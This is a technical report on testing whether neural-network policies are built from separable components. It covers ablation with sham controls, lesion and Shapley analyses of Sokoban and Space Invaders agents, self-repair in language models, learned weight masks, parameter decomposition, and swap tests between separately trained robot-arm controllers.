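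To measure the fault without this drift, the tester can record what the intact policy observes, feed the recording to the ablated policy, and count how often it chooses a different action. Its mistakes then can't lead it anywhere new. (A policy with memory can still accumulate errors internally.)

A sham control can then measure how much drift alone lowers success. The tester runs the intact policy but replaces 2% of its actions with random ones. If success again falls to about 30%, drift is enough to explain the ablation result. If it falls only to 80%, the ablated policy must be making its mistakes at more important moments, which makes the loss of a specific skill more plausible.

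### Ablating a policy that plays Sokoban

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network contains a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and helps to cause them. The plan improves over the first few steps of a level, and the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start, which gives the network more time to compute.

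A follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan in individual channels. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations with one value for each square of the board. In 59 of them, called "path channels", activity on a square indicates which way a box or the agent will later move from that square. The other 37 carry information such as the next action and the positions of the targets, along with patterns that the researchers could not interpret.

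Taufeeque and colleagues removed a channel's memory but kept its response to the current board. They set the channel's previous value to zero, then let the network recompute the channel from the board and the channels they had not zeroed. Blanking the channel entirely would have removed both the memory and the response. The solve rate fell as follows.

| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate |
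|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they ablate equal numbers of channels, and ablating 59 channels might do more harm than ablating 37 whatever the channels contain. Ablating the path channels still did about four times as much harm. This control does not match the channels for activity, so part of the difference could come from how much each ablation disturbs the network.

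The 10.5% reflects how much the policy relies on information the 37 other channels carry over from earlier steps, not how much it relies on the channels overall. Eight of these channels hold the agent's next action. Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take a different action in 99.7% of cases by editing four of them, and in 98.9% by editing the other four. The agent's behaviour therefore depends almost completely on these eight channels, but they need little memory because the network computes the next action afresh at each step.

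Blunter ablations gave less information. Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced whole internal signals with their averages at the start of each step. The network solved no levels when they did this to its hidden state, which carries information between steps, or to any of three gates that control what it stores and passes on. Doing the same to a fourth gate, the forget gate, reduced performance by only 2.66%. A fall to zero shows that the network needs a part, but not what the part is for.

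All these results are for whole levels, each with four boxes. Scoring each box separately, or comparing the ablated and intact networks' actions on boards from the intact network's rollouts, would help show whether the ablated network plans badly throughout or makes a single push that leaves the level unsolvable. The ablation figures also come from a single network, although four others trained separately developed similar path channels.

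### Lesioning every part of a small network

Removing one component at a time doesn't show what happens when several are missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used a policy small enough to investigate this thoroughly. It plays Space Invaders, in which the player shoots descending aliens and dodges their fire. An evolutionary algorithm produced its wiring and weights by repeatedly mutating and crossing networks and keeping those that played best.

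The policy has 19 neurons and 51 connections. A separate network compresses each frame of the game into six numbers, and the policy receives two frames at a time, so it has 12 input neurons. It has six output neurons, one for each possible action. Fakhar and Hilgetag label the inputs with negative numbers, and neuron 0 is the output for "no action".

The policy scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1652 for a human. Two controls helped show that it had learned something. It scored 175 when the experimenters fed it noise instead of the game and 129 when they shuffled its weights, so its score depended both on seeing the game and on having these particular weights. The controls also provide a floor for the lesions, because a lesioned policy that scores about 150 has lost more or less everything it learned.

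Fakhar and Hilgetag cut connections by setting them to zero, and removed a neuron by cutting all its connections. They ran 512 trials of 16 games for each single lesion. Removing input −1 or input −9 did more harm than removing any other neuron. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself crippled the policy and did more harm than cutting any other connection. Removing neuron 0 entirely hardly affected the policy, even though this cut the same connection along with the neuron's 10 others.

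This happens because the outputs compete. Input −4 excites neuron 0, but the neuron's inhibitory connection to itself normally keeps its activity low. Without that connection, input −4 drives neuron 0 until "no action" beats the other outputs, and the agent stands still while the aliens shoot at it. Removing the whole neuron also removes the input from −4, so "no action" never wins. To confirm this, Fakhar and Hilgetag cut two connections, the self-connection and the one from −4, and performance recovered. Neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect when a second lesion repairs the damage done by the first.

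The frozen agent is another case where a small fault looks like the loss of a skill. It can no longer aim or dodge, but the connections it used to do so are still there.

### Averaging over all lesions

Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed components in combination and estimated each one's Shapley value. This measure comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. To calculate it, the tester starts with every component removed, restores them one at a time in some order, and notes how much the score changes when component *i* comes back. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

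φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ].

Here *n* is the number of components, *R* is an ordering of them, *S_R* is the set of components before *i* in that ordering, and *v* is the score with only the listed components in place. The components' values add up to the intact score minus the score with everything removed. Fakhar and Hilgetag say they add up to 337, which is exact only if a fully lesioned policy scores zero.

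Even 19 neurons have over 500,000 subsets, and 51 connections have more than two quadrillion. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which required about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and its self-connection first among the connections. The connection from −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made no difference.

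They conclude that single lesions give a biased picture. That is fair if the aim is to understand how the policy works, because the single lesions missed the conflict between the two connections. But if the aim is to find out whether the intact policy needs neuron 0, the single lesion correctly shows that it doesn't. The Shapley value measures something different, because it averages the neuron's effect over thousands of badly damaged policies, most of which would never be used.

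The lesions that most changed the correlations between neurons' activities also tended to lower the score most. This agreement supports the ranking from single lesions less than it might seem to, because both measures came from the same single lesions and could both miss what happens when two parts are removed together.

A neuron's activity is also an unreliable guide to how much it contributes to the output. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) calculated Shapley values at each moment for a network that predicted a chaotic signal. One neuron's activity barely fluctuated, but it contributed a lot to the output because later operations amplified its signal. Choosing which neurons to ablate by their activity would have missed it.

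The Space Invaders results come from one network that did not play very well. Fakhar and Hilgetag selected it from 32 candidates because it had reached 1300 points during evolution, but it later averaged 337, which suggests that luck played some part in the selection. The results show that paradoxical lesions can occur in a tiny policy with fixed weights, but not how common they are in larger ones.

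### Contributions and interactions

A Shapley value tells the tester how much a component contributes on average, but not how it works with the others. Suppose a system has two components, A and B, and scores 100 intact and 0 with both removed. With only two possible orders, the formula for A becomes

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)].

If the two components are redundant, either one alone scores 100. Restoring A first adds 100 and restoring it second adds nothing, so its value is the average, 50. If they are additive, each scores 50 alone, and A adds 50 in either order. If both are needed, each scores 0 alone. A then adds nothing when restored first and 100 when restored second, so its value is again 50.

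To tell these systems apart, the tester needs the interaction:

I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

| System | Score of A or B alone | Loss when A or B is removed | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 100 | 0 | 50 and 50 | −100 |
| Additive | 50 | 50 | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| Jointly necessary | 0 | 100 | 50 and 50 | +100 |

The interaction is what the system loses when A is removed (the ablation test) minus what A achieves by itself (the isolation test). The Shapley value averages these two numbers, so it does not show the difference between them.

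The interaction can also mislead if the tester reports nothing else. For example, the policy with Fakhar and Hilgetag's two connections works with both, with neither, and with the self-connection alone, but freezes with the connection from −4 alone. If a working policy scores 100 and a frozen one scores 0, the interaction is 100 − 100 − 0 + 100 = +100. Two jointly necessary components would give the same value, although this policy works without either connection. The Shapley values distinguish the two cases, since here they are +50 for the self-connection and −50 for the connection from −4.

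In the full network, Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged each pair's interaction over the states of the other connections, and this pair had by far the strongest positive interaction. The evidence for the other pairs is weaker because the researchers sampled 100 orders instead of 1,000 to save computing time and chose the cutoff for a notable interaction arbitrarily.

Interactions also depend on what the tester scores. In the key-and-door room, neither controller can complete the task alone, but together they complete 12 training layouts, so the interaction on the whole task is +12. If the tester scores only fetching, the fetching controller succeeds in 12 layouts with or without the door controller, and the interaction is 0. Two memorised routes have an interaction of 0 even when the whole task is scored, because each route completes its own layout without the other. An interaction near zero is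 therefore a sign of separate parts, but those parts may correspond to subtasks or only to layouts.

### Self-repair

Removing an important component can have little effect, because other parts make up for its absence. McGrath and colleagues found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters that was completing factual statements. They removed whole layers of attention heads and compared two effects on the score of the word the model had predicted.

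The direct effect is how much a layer's own output raises that score with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score falls when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers are allowed to change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because later layers also lose one of their inputs. After an ablation, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and other later layers that had been lowering the predicted word's score lowered it less. These changes were largest in the middle of the network, where they offset about 70% of the drop in score.

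McGrath and colleagues found such backups in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training. An earlier hypothesis was that networks learn backups from dropout, but this result shows that dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from models running on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before. The normalisation step may account for about 30% of self-repair, and they doubted that any single mechanism could explain the rest.

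Ahmad and colleagues argue that one can. In their view, nothing switches on after an ablation. Some later neurons already work against the component in the intact network, and once the component has gone they have nothing left to oppose. To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge statements true or false, and changed the dose λ of the main truth signal in small steps. For each later neuron or direction, they measured its contribution *E* to the correct answer and fitted a straight line:

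E(λ) = own + γ·λ.

A negative γ means the part opposes the signal. Ahmad and colleagues found that contributions changed gradually, whereas a dormant backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone and then rise. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 81 directions the signal could reach, 52 opposed it, 16 reinforced it and 13 had no reliable slope.

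This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task, but weaker evidence for a single mechanism everywhere. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they were linked to words for truth and falsity, and other smooth curves would also fit so few doses. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, so the mix of causes may differ between tasks.

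*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that later parts of undamaged networks often oppose earlier ones. In 5 of 7 families of language models, adjacent layers partly cancelled each other's output. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed accordingly. But the pattern was absent from GPT-2, the model in which backup heads were first described, so it can't account for all self-repair.

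*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines those backup heads. GPT-2 reads a mention of Mary and John, then has to complete a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone. Three heads help it write "Mary". Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, so the interaction is negative, as in the redundant system.

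To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. As a sham control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the figure fell to about 40%. So the backups became important because of which heads were missing, not just because the model was damaged.

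When testing for compositionality, it matters whether the compensating part is a spare copy of the main part or had been suppressing it. A spare fetching controller would pass the isolation test because it can fetch when run alone, while a part that only suppresses the main controller would fail.

These studies all concern language models. A policy can also compensate for an ablation without a backup inside the network, because it observes the results of its mistakes. An agent that walks past the key can detect this on the next step and turn around. When an ablation does surprisingly little harm, the tester should therefore check how the rollouts changed as well as whether they succeeded, and then repeat the ablation with the likely backups removed too.

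### Neural reuse

Neural reuse creates the opposite difficulty. When one component serves several behaviours, removing it harms all of them. For example, two decision tasks might share a component that makes comparisons, and removing it would harm both.

Evolved agents are a likely place to find reuse, since evolution modifies working networks instead of designing new ones. In the Space Invaders policy, for example, instead of deleting the troublesome connection from input −4 to the "no action" neuron, evolution added an inhibitory connection that cancels its effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag scored only the game as a whole, so it is unknown whether the policy uses the same neurons for dodging and shooting. They suggest calculating each neuron's contribution to separate parts of the behaviour. A neuron with a high value for both dodging and shooting would then be a candidate for reuse.

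The Sokoban network gives a clearer example, although it was trained by reinforcement learning rather than evolved. It builds a plan by extending a path one square at a time, using weights that pass activity from each square to the next. When a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative activity, which the same weights carry back along the path. This erases the path. Deleting the weights would therefore destroy the network's ability both to extend a plan and to abandon a bad one.

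Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two uses by changing the signal but not the weights. In one level, they forced the negative activity near a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They then repeated this in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a square with negative activity. The change stopped the fading in 85% of cases in the channels that hold long-term plans, but in only 49% in the short-term channels, probably because negative activity there also helps the network choose between competing paths.

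## Running a component on its own

An isolation test takes two forms. If the component is a set of weights inside a larger network, the tester switches off the other weights and runs what is left. If it is a skill, such as opening the door, the tester puts the agent where that skill would normally begin and lets the skill run.

Either form of the test can produce a misleading pass. Searching for the right weights may create an ability that the full network never used. A skill may succeed from the tester's starting states but fail from the states in which other skills leave the agent.

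### Learning a mask

To find which weights in a trained network carry out a subtask, the tester freezes the network and learns a mask over its weights. Csordás and colleagues give every weight a probability of staying in the network, starting at 0.9. At each training step, they draw random masks from these probabilities, measure how well the masked network does the subtask, and adjust the probabilities. A penalty lowers the probability of any weight that is unnecessary for the subtask. After training, they keep the weights with a probability above one half. The mask has to keep or remove each weight entirely, because intermediate values would rescale the weights, and training the mask could then create a new function instead of selecting an existing one.

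Lepori and colleagues use a method without random draws. Each weight *w* gets a score *s*, and the search minimises

L = L_subtask(w · σ(βs)) + λ · Σ σ(βs),

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and the second term penalises every weight that stays. When β is 1, a score of 0.05 multiplies its weight by 0.51 and a score of −0.05 multiplies it by 0.49, so small changes to the scores have small effects and the search can follow them. Lepori and colleagues gradually raise β to 200, where the same two scores give 0.99995 and 0.00005. For the final tests they replace these values with 1 and 0.

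A tester could do this with a policy by training the mask to reproduce the intact policy's actions during fetching. That would constrain the search more than rewarding any behaviour that reaches the key.

### Subroutines in image and language models

Lepori and colleagues trained networks, none of them policies, to find the odd one out among four items using a rule that combined two subroutines. Each of the three picture tasks combined two of these subroutines: determining whether one shape lay inside another, whether the shapes touched, and how many shapes there were. For sentences, one task combined the number (singular or plural) of the subject with that of the verb, and the other combined the number of a pronoun such as "himself" with that of the noun it refers to.

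To find the "inside" subnetwork, they trained a mask on sets of pictures in which only "inside" mattered. They then used two test sets in which three of every four pictures followed the whole rule. The odd picture broke only the "inside" condition in the first set and only the "touching" condition in the second. A subnetwork that computes only "inside" should do well on the first set and score at chance (25%) on the second. The network without that subnetwork should do the reverse.

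They trained three networks for each task, each starting from different random weights, and three masks for each subroutine in each network. The image networks were two convolutional designs, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and the language network was the four-layer BERT-Small. A fourth design, the vision transformer, never learned the tasks well enough to test.

When run in isolation, the subnetworks did significantly better on their own subroutine than on the other one in all 16 combinations of network design, task and subroutine. The ablation test gave a significant difference in only eight of the 16.

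| Task | Network | Subroutines with a significant ablation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inside and touching | ResNet50 | Neither |
| Inside and touching | Wide ResNet50 | Touching |
| Inside and number of shapes | ResNet50 | Both |
| Inside and number of shapes | Wide ResNet50 | Neither |
| Touching and number of shapes | ResNet50 | Touching |
| Touching and number of shapes | Wide ResNet50 | Touching |
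| Subject and verb | BERT-Small | Subject |
| Pronoun and its noun | BERT-Small | Both |

Language networks that started from general language training gave the expected ablation pattern more reliably. Comparable pretraining on pictures made no clear difference.

Lepori and colleagues infer from the ResNet50 results that the network detects touching in a small, separate subnetwork and handles number more diffusely. But in two of the three networks, the touching subnetwork was not small. The masks for touching kept 31–42% of the weights they covered, while the masks for number kept less than 3%. The search found tiny subnetworks that could distinguish different numbers of shapes, but removing them did not selectively harm that ability. They may have been one copy among several, or the search may have assembled them from weights that the network used for something else.

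Two details of this experiment are easy to miss when replicating it. First, the masks often covered only the later layers, so a subnetwork run "alone" still used all the earlier layers. Second, Lepori and colleagues searched over 24 settings for each subroutine in each network, discarded masks that performed the subroutine poorly, and kept the one with the largest ablation difference on validation data. They measured the final results on separate test data, so the difference is not merely a product of selecting on noise. But the results describe the most modular division they found, and a typical mask might look less modular.

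### Did the search find the skill or create it?

The main objection to learned masks is that a search over so many subsets of weights can find a working subnetwork in almost any network. For example, an untrained neuron might receive the same signal through four random weights of 0.9, −1.3, 0.4 and 0.6, which together multiply the signal by 0.6. If the subtask is to pass the signal on unchanged, a mask that keeps only the last two weights does it perfectly, although the weights were never trained. Twenty weights have over a million subsets, and real networks have millions of weights. Lepori and colleagues cite Ramanujan and colleagues, who found subnetworks that performed well inside networks with random weights.

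The control is to train the same mask on an untrained network. When Lepori and colleagues did this, they again found subnetworks that could perform the target subroutine but not the other one. Passing an isolation test with a learned mask is therefore poor evidence by itself, since an untrained network can pass too.

Ablation did not produce the expected pattern in untrained networks. ResNet50 fell to chance on everything, and BERT-Small often did better on the subroutine whose subnetwork was missing. Three of the six results from trained ResNet50s did not differ significantly from the untrained ones: both subroutines of the inside-and-touching task, and number in the touching-and-number task. The same three showed no significant ablation difference in the table.

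This control is less demanding for ablation than for isolation, because an untrained network already performs at chance and has no second skill for the ablation to spare. Lepori and colleagues also reused the mask settings they had tuned on the trained networks instead of searching for settings that suited the untrained ones. Testing a sham subtask in the trained network would be a useful addition. In the key-and-door room, the tester could train a mask for walking to a corner that the policy has never had a reason to visit. If the search finds a good subnetwork for that too, a pass on fetching is only weak evidence that the policy has a fetching component.

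Csordás and colleagues used another check to see whether masking had changed the operation. They applied masks to about half of a network's weights, either in the early layers or in the later ones, and left the rest intact. If the search had built a new operation, the masked layers should be incompatible with the original ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, except when they masked the early layers of a very large feedforward network trained on two additions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that this network had several parallel pathways for the same sum and that the mask had cut some of them in half, since a smaller version behaved like the other networks. The check takes little extra work and would also work on a policy. The tester could combine the masked early layers with the intact later ones and run full rollouts.

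They also trained pairs of masks for the same target on the same network. On average, 93% of the weights kept by at least one mask were kept by both. So the masks were not arbitrary picks from many equally good subsets, at least in the small image network they used.

### Do networks reuse the same weights?

If a policy fetches keys for both doors and chests, it could use one fetching component for both or learn fetching separately for each. A tester can distinguish these cases by learning a mask for each use and comparing the two. In one of several experiments on reuse, Csordás and colleagues found two separate adders in networks that did two additions.

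In one experiment, networks had to add or multiply the same pair of inputs, depending on an instruction. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than near the inputs and outputs, so there was some specialisation. With only the addition weights kept, a feedforward network tended to add even when the instruction was to multiply. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

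In another experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Each task needed only a new first layer to undo the shuffle, so the network could have reused all its later layers. Yet it shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier tasks while it still had unused weights, and shared more only when those ran out.

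The experiment closest to compositional generalisation used SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into a sequence of moves. Csordás and colleagues first trained networks on all kinds of commands, so the weights could handle all of them. They then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations. If the network had a general routine for "twice", a mask trained on this subset should have kept it. But the masked network did badly on combinations with "jump". In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the weights leading to the "jump" output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate weights for particular combinations.

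That conclusion is plausible, but the penalty on weights allows another. A network with a general routine for "twice" still needs some weights to carry "jump" into it. The subset never uses those weights, so the penalty favors deleting them even if the routine is shared. Lepori and colleagues also point out that the experiment did not look for a subnetwork that performs "repeat" for any verb, which would be the more direct test.

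### Splitting the weights without naming the subtasks

A mask can only find subtasks that the tester has already named. In parameter decomposition, researchers first split all of a network's weights into components, then find out what each one does. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires the components to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible used in any one computation. An earlier method needed a lot of memory because each component was as large as the whole network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the newer method uses much simpler components and learns how important each one is for each input.

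Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a complete language model, a small one with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces,

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ,

where each piece reads a single direction in the incoming activations (V) and writes to a single direction in the outgoing ones (U). A second network estimates each piece's importance *g* for the current input, from 0 to 1. During training, the piece's strength can take any value between *g* and 1, and the model's output should stay the same whatever the values are. Bushnaq and colleagues try random strengths and also strengths that an optimiser has chosen to do as much damage as possible.

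This is stricter than asking whether all the unimportant pieces can be removed at once. In the Space Invaders policy, an ordinary mask could remove both the "no action" neuron's self-connection and its connection from input −4. Under the stricter rule, the self-connection counts as important, because the agent freezes if only the connection from input −4 is restored.

About 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Running only the pieces with an importance above zero, which is an isolation test for each input, raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces that supposedly did not matter also affected the output more than they should have. Optimising their strengths to do damage made the output diverge from the original by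 0.83 after 20 steps and by 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is not robust to this, although they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

The objection to masks applies here in a modified form. The network that estimates importance is trained and makes a new selection at every position, so the selection could supply some of the competence. Requiring the output to stay the same when the other pieces are restored makes this harder. Scale is also a question for policies, since a component such as "fetch the key" would probably consist of many pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group pieces into larger components but rarely used it, because most pieces were interpretable individually.

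### Starting a skill where it normally begins

In the second form of the isolation test, the tester defines when a skill should start and what counts as success, then runs the skill by itself many times. This requires no search through the weights. The atomic-quality probe of Qin and colleagues is an example.

Some controllers are designed in a way that makes this test easy. In *Evolution of a Subsumption Architecture Neurocontroller*, Togelius's simulated robot has to approach the correct one of two lights, avoid obstacles, and learn from feedback which light is correct. Togelius evolved a small network to approach a light, froze it, added a second network to avoid obstacles, froze that too, and added a third for learning. Higher layers can override or steer lower ones, but lower layers never depend on higher ones. The light-seeking layer must therefore work alone, as it did when it evolved,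 but the learning layer does nothing useful without a layer that can steer towards a light.

The same experiments show why testers should keep testing old skills on their own. In one, Togelius evolved a single network to seek the light in an empty arena, then added obstacles and continued evolving it. The network did badly with obstacles, and when Togelius removed them, it was also much worse at seeking the light than before, so the later evolution had damaged the earlier skill. Scores on the full task could not have distinguished that loss from a failure to learn obstacle avoidance.

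### When each skill passes and the chain fails

A skill can succeed when tested alone and still fail in a sequence, because the previous skill may leave the agent in a state the next one never learned to start from. Suppose a robot grasps a cup successfully 98% of the time, and pours successfully 98% of the time when the cup starts out held by the handle. Multiplying the two gives a 96% chance of completing both. Both test results are accurate, but the pouring test didn't cover cups held by the rim. If 40% of successful grasps end that way, and pouring from there works only 10% of the time, the chance of completing both is 0.98 × (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.10), or about 62%.

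In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap. They trained π0.5, a general robot policy, on short demonstrations of single subtasks, then tested it on long sequences in simulation. In the Swap Block environment, it succeeded on 98% of single subtasks, but its success rate per subtask was only about 53% when it received one instruction describing 14 subtasks. They then added Orchestra, a software layer that splits the instruction into subtasks, gives the policy one at a time, and decides when to move on. This raised the rate to 86% with the same policy.

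These rates count only subtasks the robot attempted, and a rollout ends at the first failure. If every subtask succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of successes before the first failure is p/(1 − p). Swap Block stops after 14 subtasks, which lowers the expected number to p(1 − p¹⁴)/(1 − p).

| Condition | *p* | Expected run without a limit | Expected run out of 14 | Reported run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
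| If single-subtask success carried over | 0.98 | 49 | 12.1 | – |
| Whole instruction at once | 0.53 | 1.1 | 1.1 | About 1 |
| Orchestra, one subtask at a time | 0.86 | 6.1 | 5.4 | More than 6 |

The close match in the last two rows is not independent confirmation. Each failed rollout contains exactly one failed subtask, so the average run must equal p/(1 − p) times the share of rollouts that end in failure. With Orchestra, an average run of more than six means that nearly all rollouts ended in failure. The first row is more informative. From the isolation test, one would have expected about 12 successes in a row and three quarters of the rollouts to finish.

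The hand-off probably accounts for less of this gap than the fall from 98% to 53% suggests, because the policy also had to work out which part of a long instruction it had reached. Wen and colleagues tested the full system without its orchestration layer, after retraining the policy on long instructions and matching demonstrations. Although that training included the states that earlier subtasks leave behind, the average run across five environments was only 1.5, compared with 7.35 for the full system. Keeping track of the instruction was evidently a large part of the problem.

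The difference between 98% and 86% is a better guide to the hand-off, since the policy worked on one subtask at a time in both cases. The failure rate still rose sevenfold. Moving to the next subtask at the wrong moment probably explains little of this increase. When Wen and colleagues told the full system exactly when each subtask was complete, the average run rose only from 7.35 to 7.37, although that system used a version of the policy with extra visual inputs. Some of the remaining failures could come from errors in the plan or from a different mix of subtasks in the two tests.

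A tester can measure the hand-off directly by saving the states in which the first skill finishes successfully, then starting the second skill from them with its usual single instruction. The policy's memory should also match what it would be at the hand-off. Orchestra clears the policy's recent images at each change of subtask, so a test that kept them would measure a different hand-off. In the cup example, pouring would score 98% from its own starting states and 63% from the saved ones.

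## Exchanging components between separately trained policies

To check whether a component is exchangeable, a tester trains several policies for the same task, moves a component from one to another, and measures how success changes. The moved component has to work with components it wasn't trained with, so the test covers how they pass information to each other as well as the component itself.

### Running a swap test

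If a policy has *K* components and the tester trains *S* versions of each from different random starting weights, there are Sᴷ ways to assemble a policy. Four versions each of four components give 256 policies, and testing them at 100 rollouts per policy takes 25,600 rollouts. Four versions each of ten components give over a million policies.

Exchanging one component at a time requires far fewer tests than trying every combination. The tester runs the *S* original policies, then replaces each of the *K* components in each policy with each of its *S* − 1 alternatives. The total is *S* + *K*·*S*(*S* − 1) policies, which for *S* = 4 is 52 with four components and 124 with ten. But the tester won't see effects that appear only when two components change together.

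A success rate *p* measured over *n* rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 100 rollouts, this is 5 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time and 3 points for one that succeeds 10% of the time. All policies should therefore start from the same 100 states, as in the ablation tests, so that the tester can count the rollouts whose outcome changed. If *b* successes became failures and *c* failures became successes, McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven when both changes are equally likely:

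p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summed from i = 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c* (and capped at 1).

With b = 3 and c = 15, for example, the test gives 0.008.

Four policies with four components each allow 48 single swaps. Two or three of these would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone, so the tester has to correct for the number of comparisons. The swaps are also not independent, because a weak component will harm all three policies that receive it. A permutation test should therefore shuffle these three results as a group.

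Two control swaps make the results easier to interpret. Replacing a component with an exact copy of itself shows how much success varies when nothing has changed. Replacing it with an untrained component shows whether success depends on having a working component there.

### Exchanging the phases of a robot task

Qin and colleagues ran swap tests on simulated robot arms. In the main task, two arms have to put a peg into a hole. The researchers divided the task into four phases, REACH, GRASP, LIFT and PLACE, and trained four controllers for each phase from different random seeds. Versions A, B, C and D used seeds 42, 7, 123 and 2024 respectively. Policy A runs the four A controllers in order. Each controller was trained separately, so the parts of policy A could not adapt to each other.

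The table shows the success rate over 100 rollouts for each REACH controller combined with each set of other controllers. The last row shows how often each REACH controller completed the task when it controlled the whole rollout, which Qin and colleagues call the atomic-quality probe.

| Source of the other three controllers | REACH A | REACH B | REACH C | REACH D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
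| Policy A | 16 | 13 | 28 | 68 | 31.3 |
| Policy B | 29 | 19 | 48 | 74 | 42.5 |
| Policy C | 8 | 0 | 31 | 77 | 29.0 |
| Policy D | 17 | 12 | 40 | 71 | 35.0 |
| Mean | 17.5 | 11.0 | 36.8 | 72.5 | 34.4 |
| REACH controller alone | 5 | 3 | 27 | 88 | – |

Giving policy D's REACH component to another policy raised success by 46 to 55 points, and swapping it out of policy D lowered success by 31 to 59 points. The average change over all twelve swaps was only a quarter of a point, because the gains and losses cancelled. Qin and colleagues conclude that an average can hide the effects of individual swaps.

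That average is still useful because it measures any advantage a controller gets from working with its own partners. Each REACH controller and each set of partners appears in the same proportion of swapped policies as of original ones, so differences in their general quality cancel out. Here there was practically no advantage, as one would expect from controllers that trained separately. In policies trained as a whole, a large advantage would suggest that the components had adapted to each other.

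Exchanging the GRASP, LIFT or PLACE controller made much less difference than exchanging the REACH controller. Mean success rates span 61.5 points across the four REACH controllers, but 7.8, 13.0 and 15.7 points across the GRASP, LIFT and PLACE controllers. These three sets of swaps serve as negative controls, showing that swapping a controller does not in itself break a policy.

The results also contain an accidental sham swap, because each original policy was measured four times, once for each phase, from the same starting states. Policy B scored 19%, 36%, 37% and 28%. The scores of A, C and D varied by 5, 9 and 7 points. A rerun from the same states can give quite a different result, so no single number in the table is very reliable. The advantage of REACH D is far larger than this noise, and it appeared in all three runs of the experiment, with mean success rates of 64%, 73% and 73%.

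### Dividing up the variation

A tester can measure how cleanly the components exchange by fitting an additive table. The success rate with partners from policy *i* and the REACH controller from policy *j* is

ρᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall mean, αᵢ is the effect of the partners, βⱼ is the effect of the REACH controller, and γᵢⱼ is whatever the first three terms leave unexplained. For REACH D with partners from policy C, the first three terms give 34.4 − 5.4 + 38.1 = 67.1. The observed rate was 77, so γ is 9.9, the largest in the table.

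The squared effects, summed over all 16 cells, are 9,161 for the REACH controller, 420 for its partners and 287 for the interaction, γ. The choice of REACH controller therefore accounts for about 93% of the variation in success rates, the rest of the policy for 4% and their interaction for 3%. Qin and colleagues do not report this division, so these figures and those in the next table were calculated for this report from their published success rates.

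| Controller exchanged | Share due to that controller | Share due to the rest of the policy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| GRASP | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| LIFT | 4% | 94% | 3% |
| PLACE | 7% | 89% | 4% |

The last three rows fit the first, since "the rest of the policy" then includes the REACH controller. If the cells were independent, sampling error alone would produce an interaction about half as large as the one measured for REACH, so the true interaction may be even smaller.

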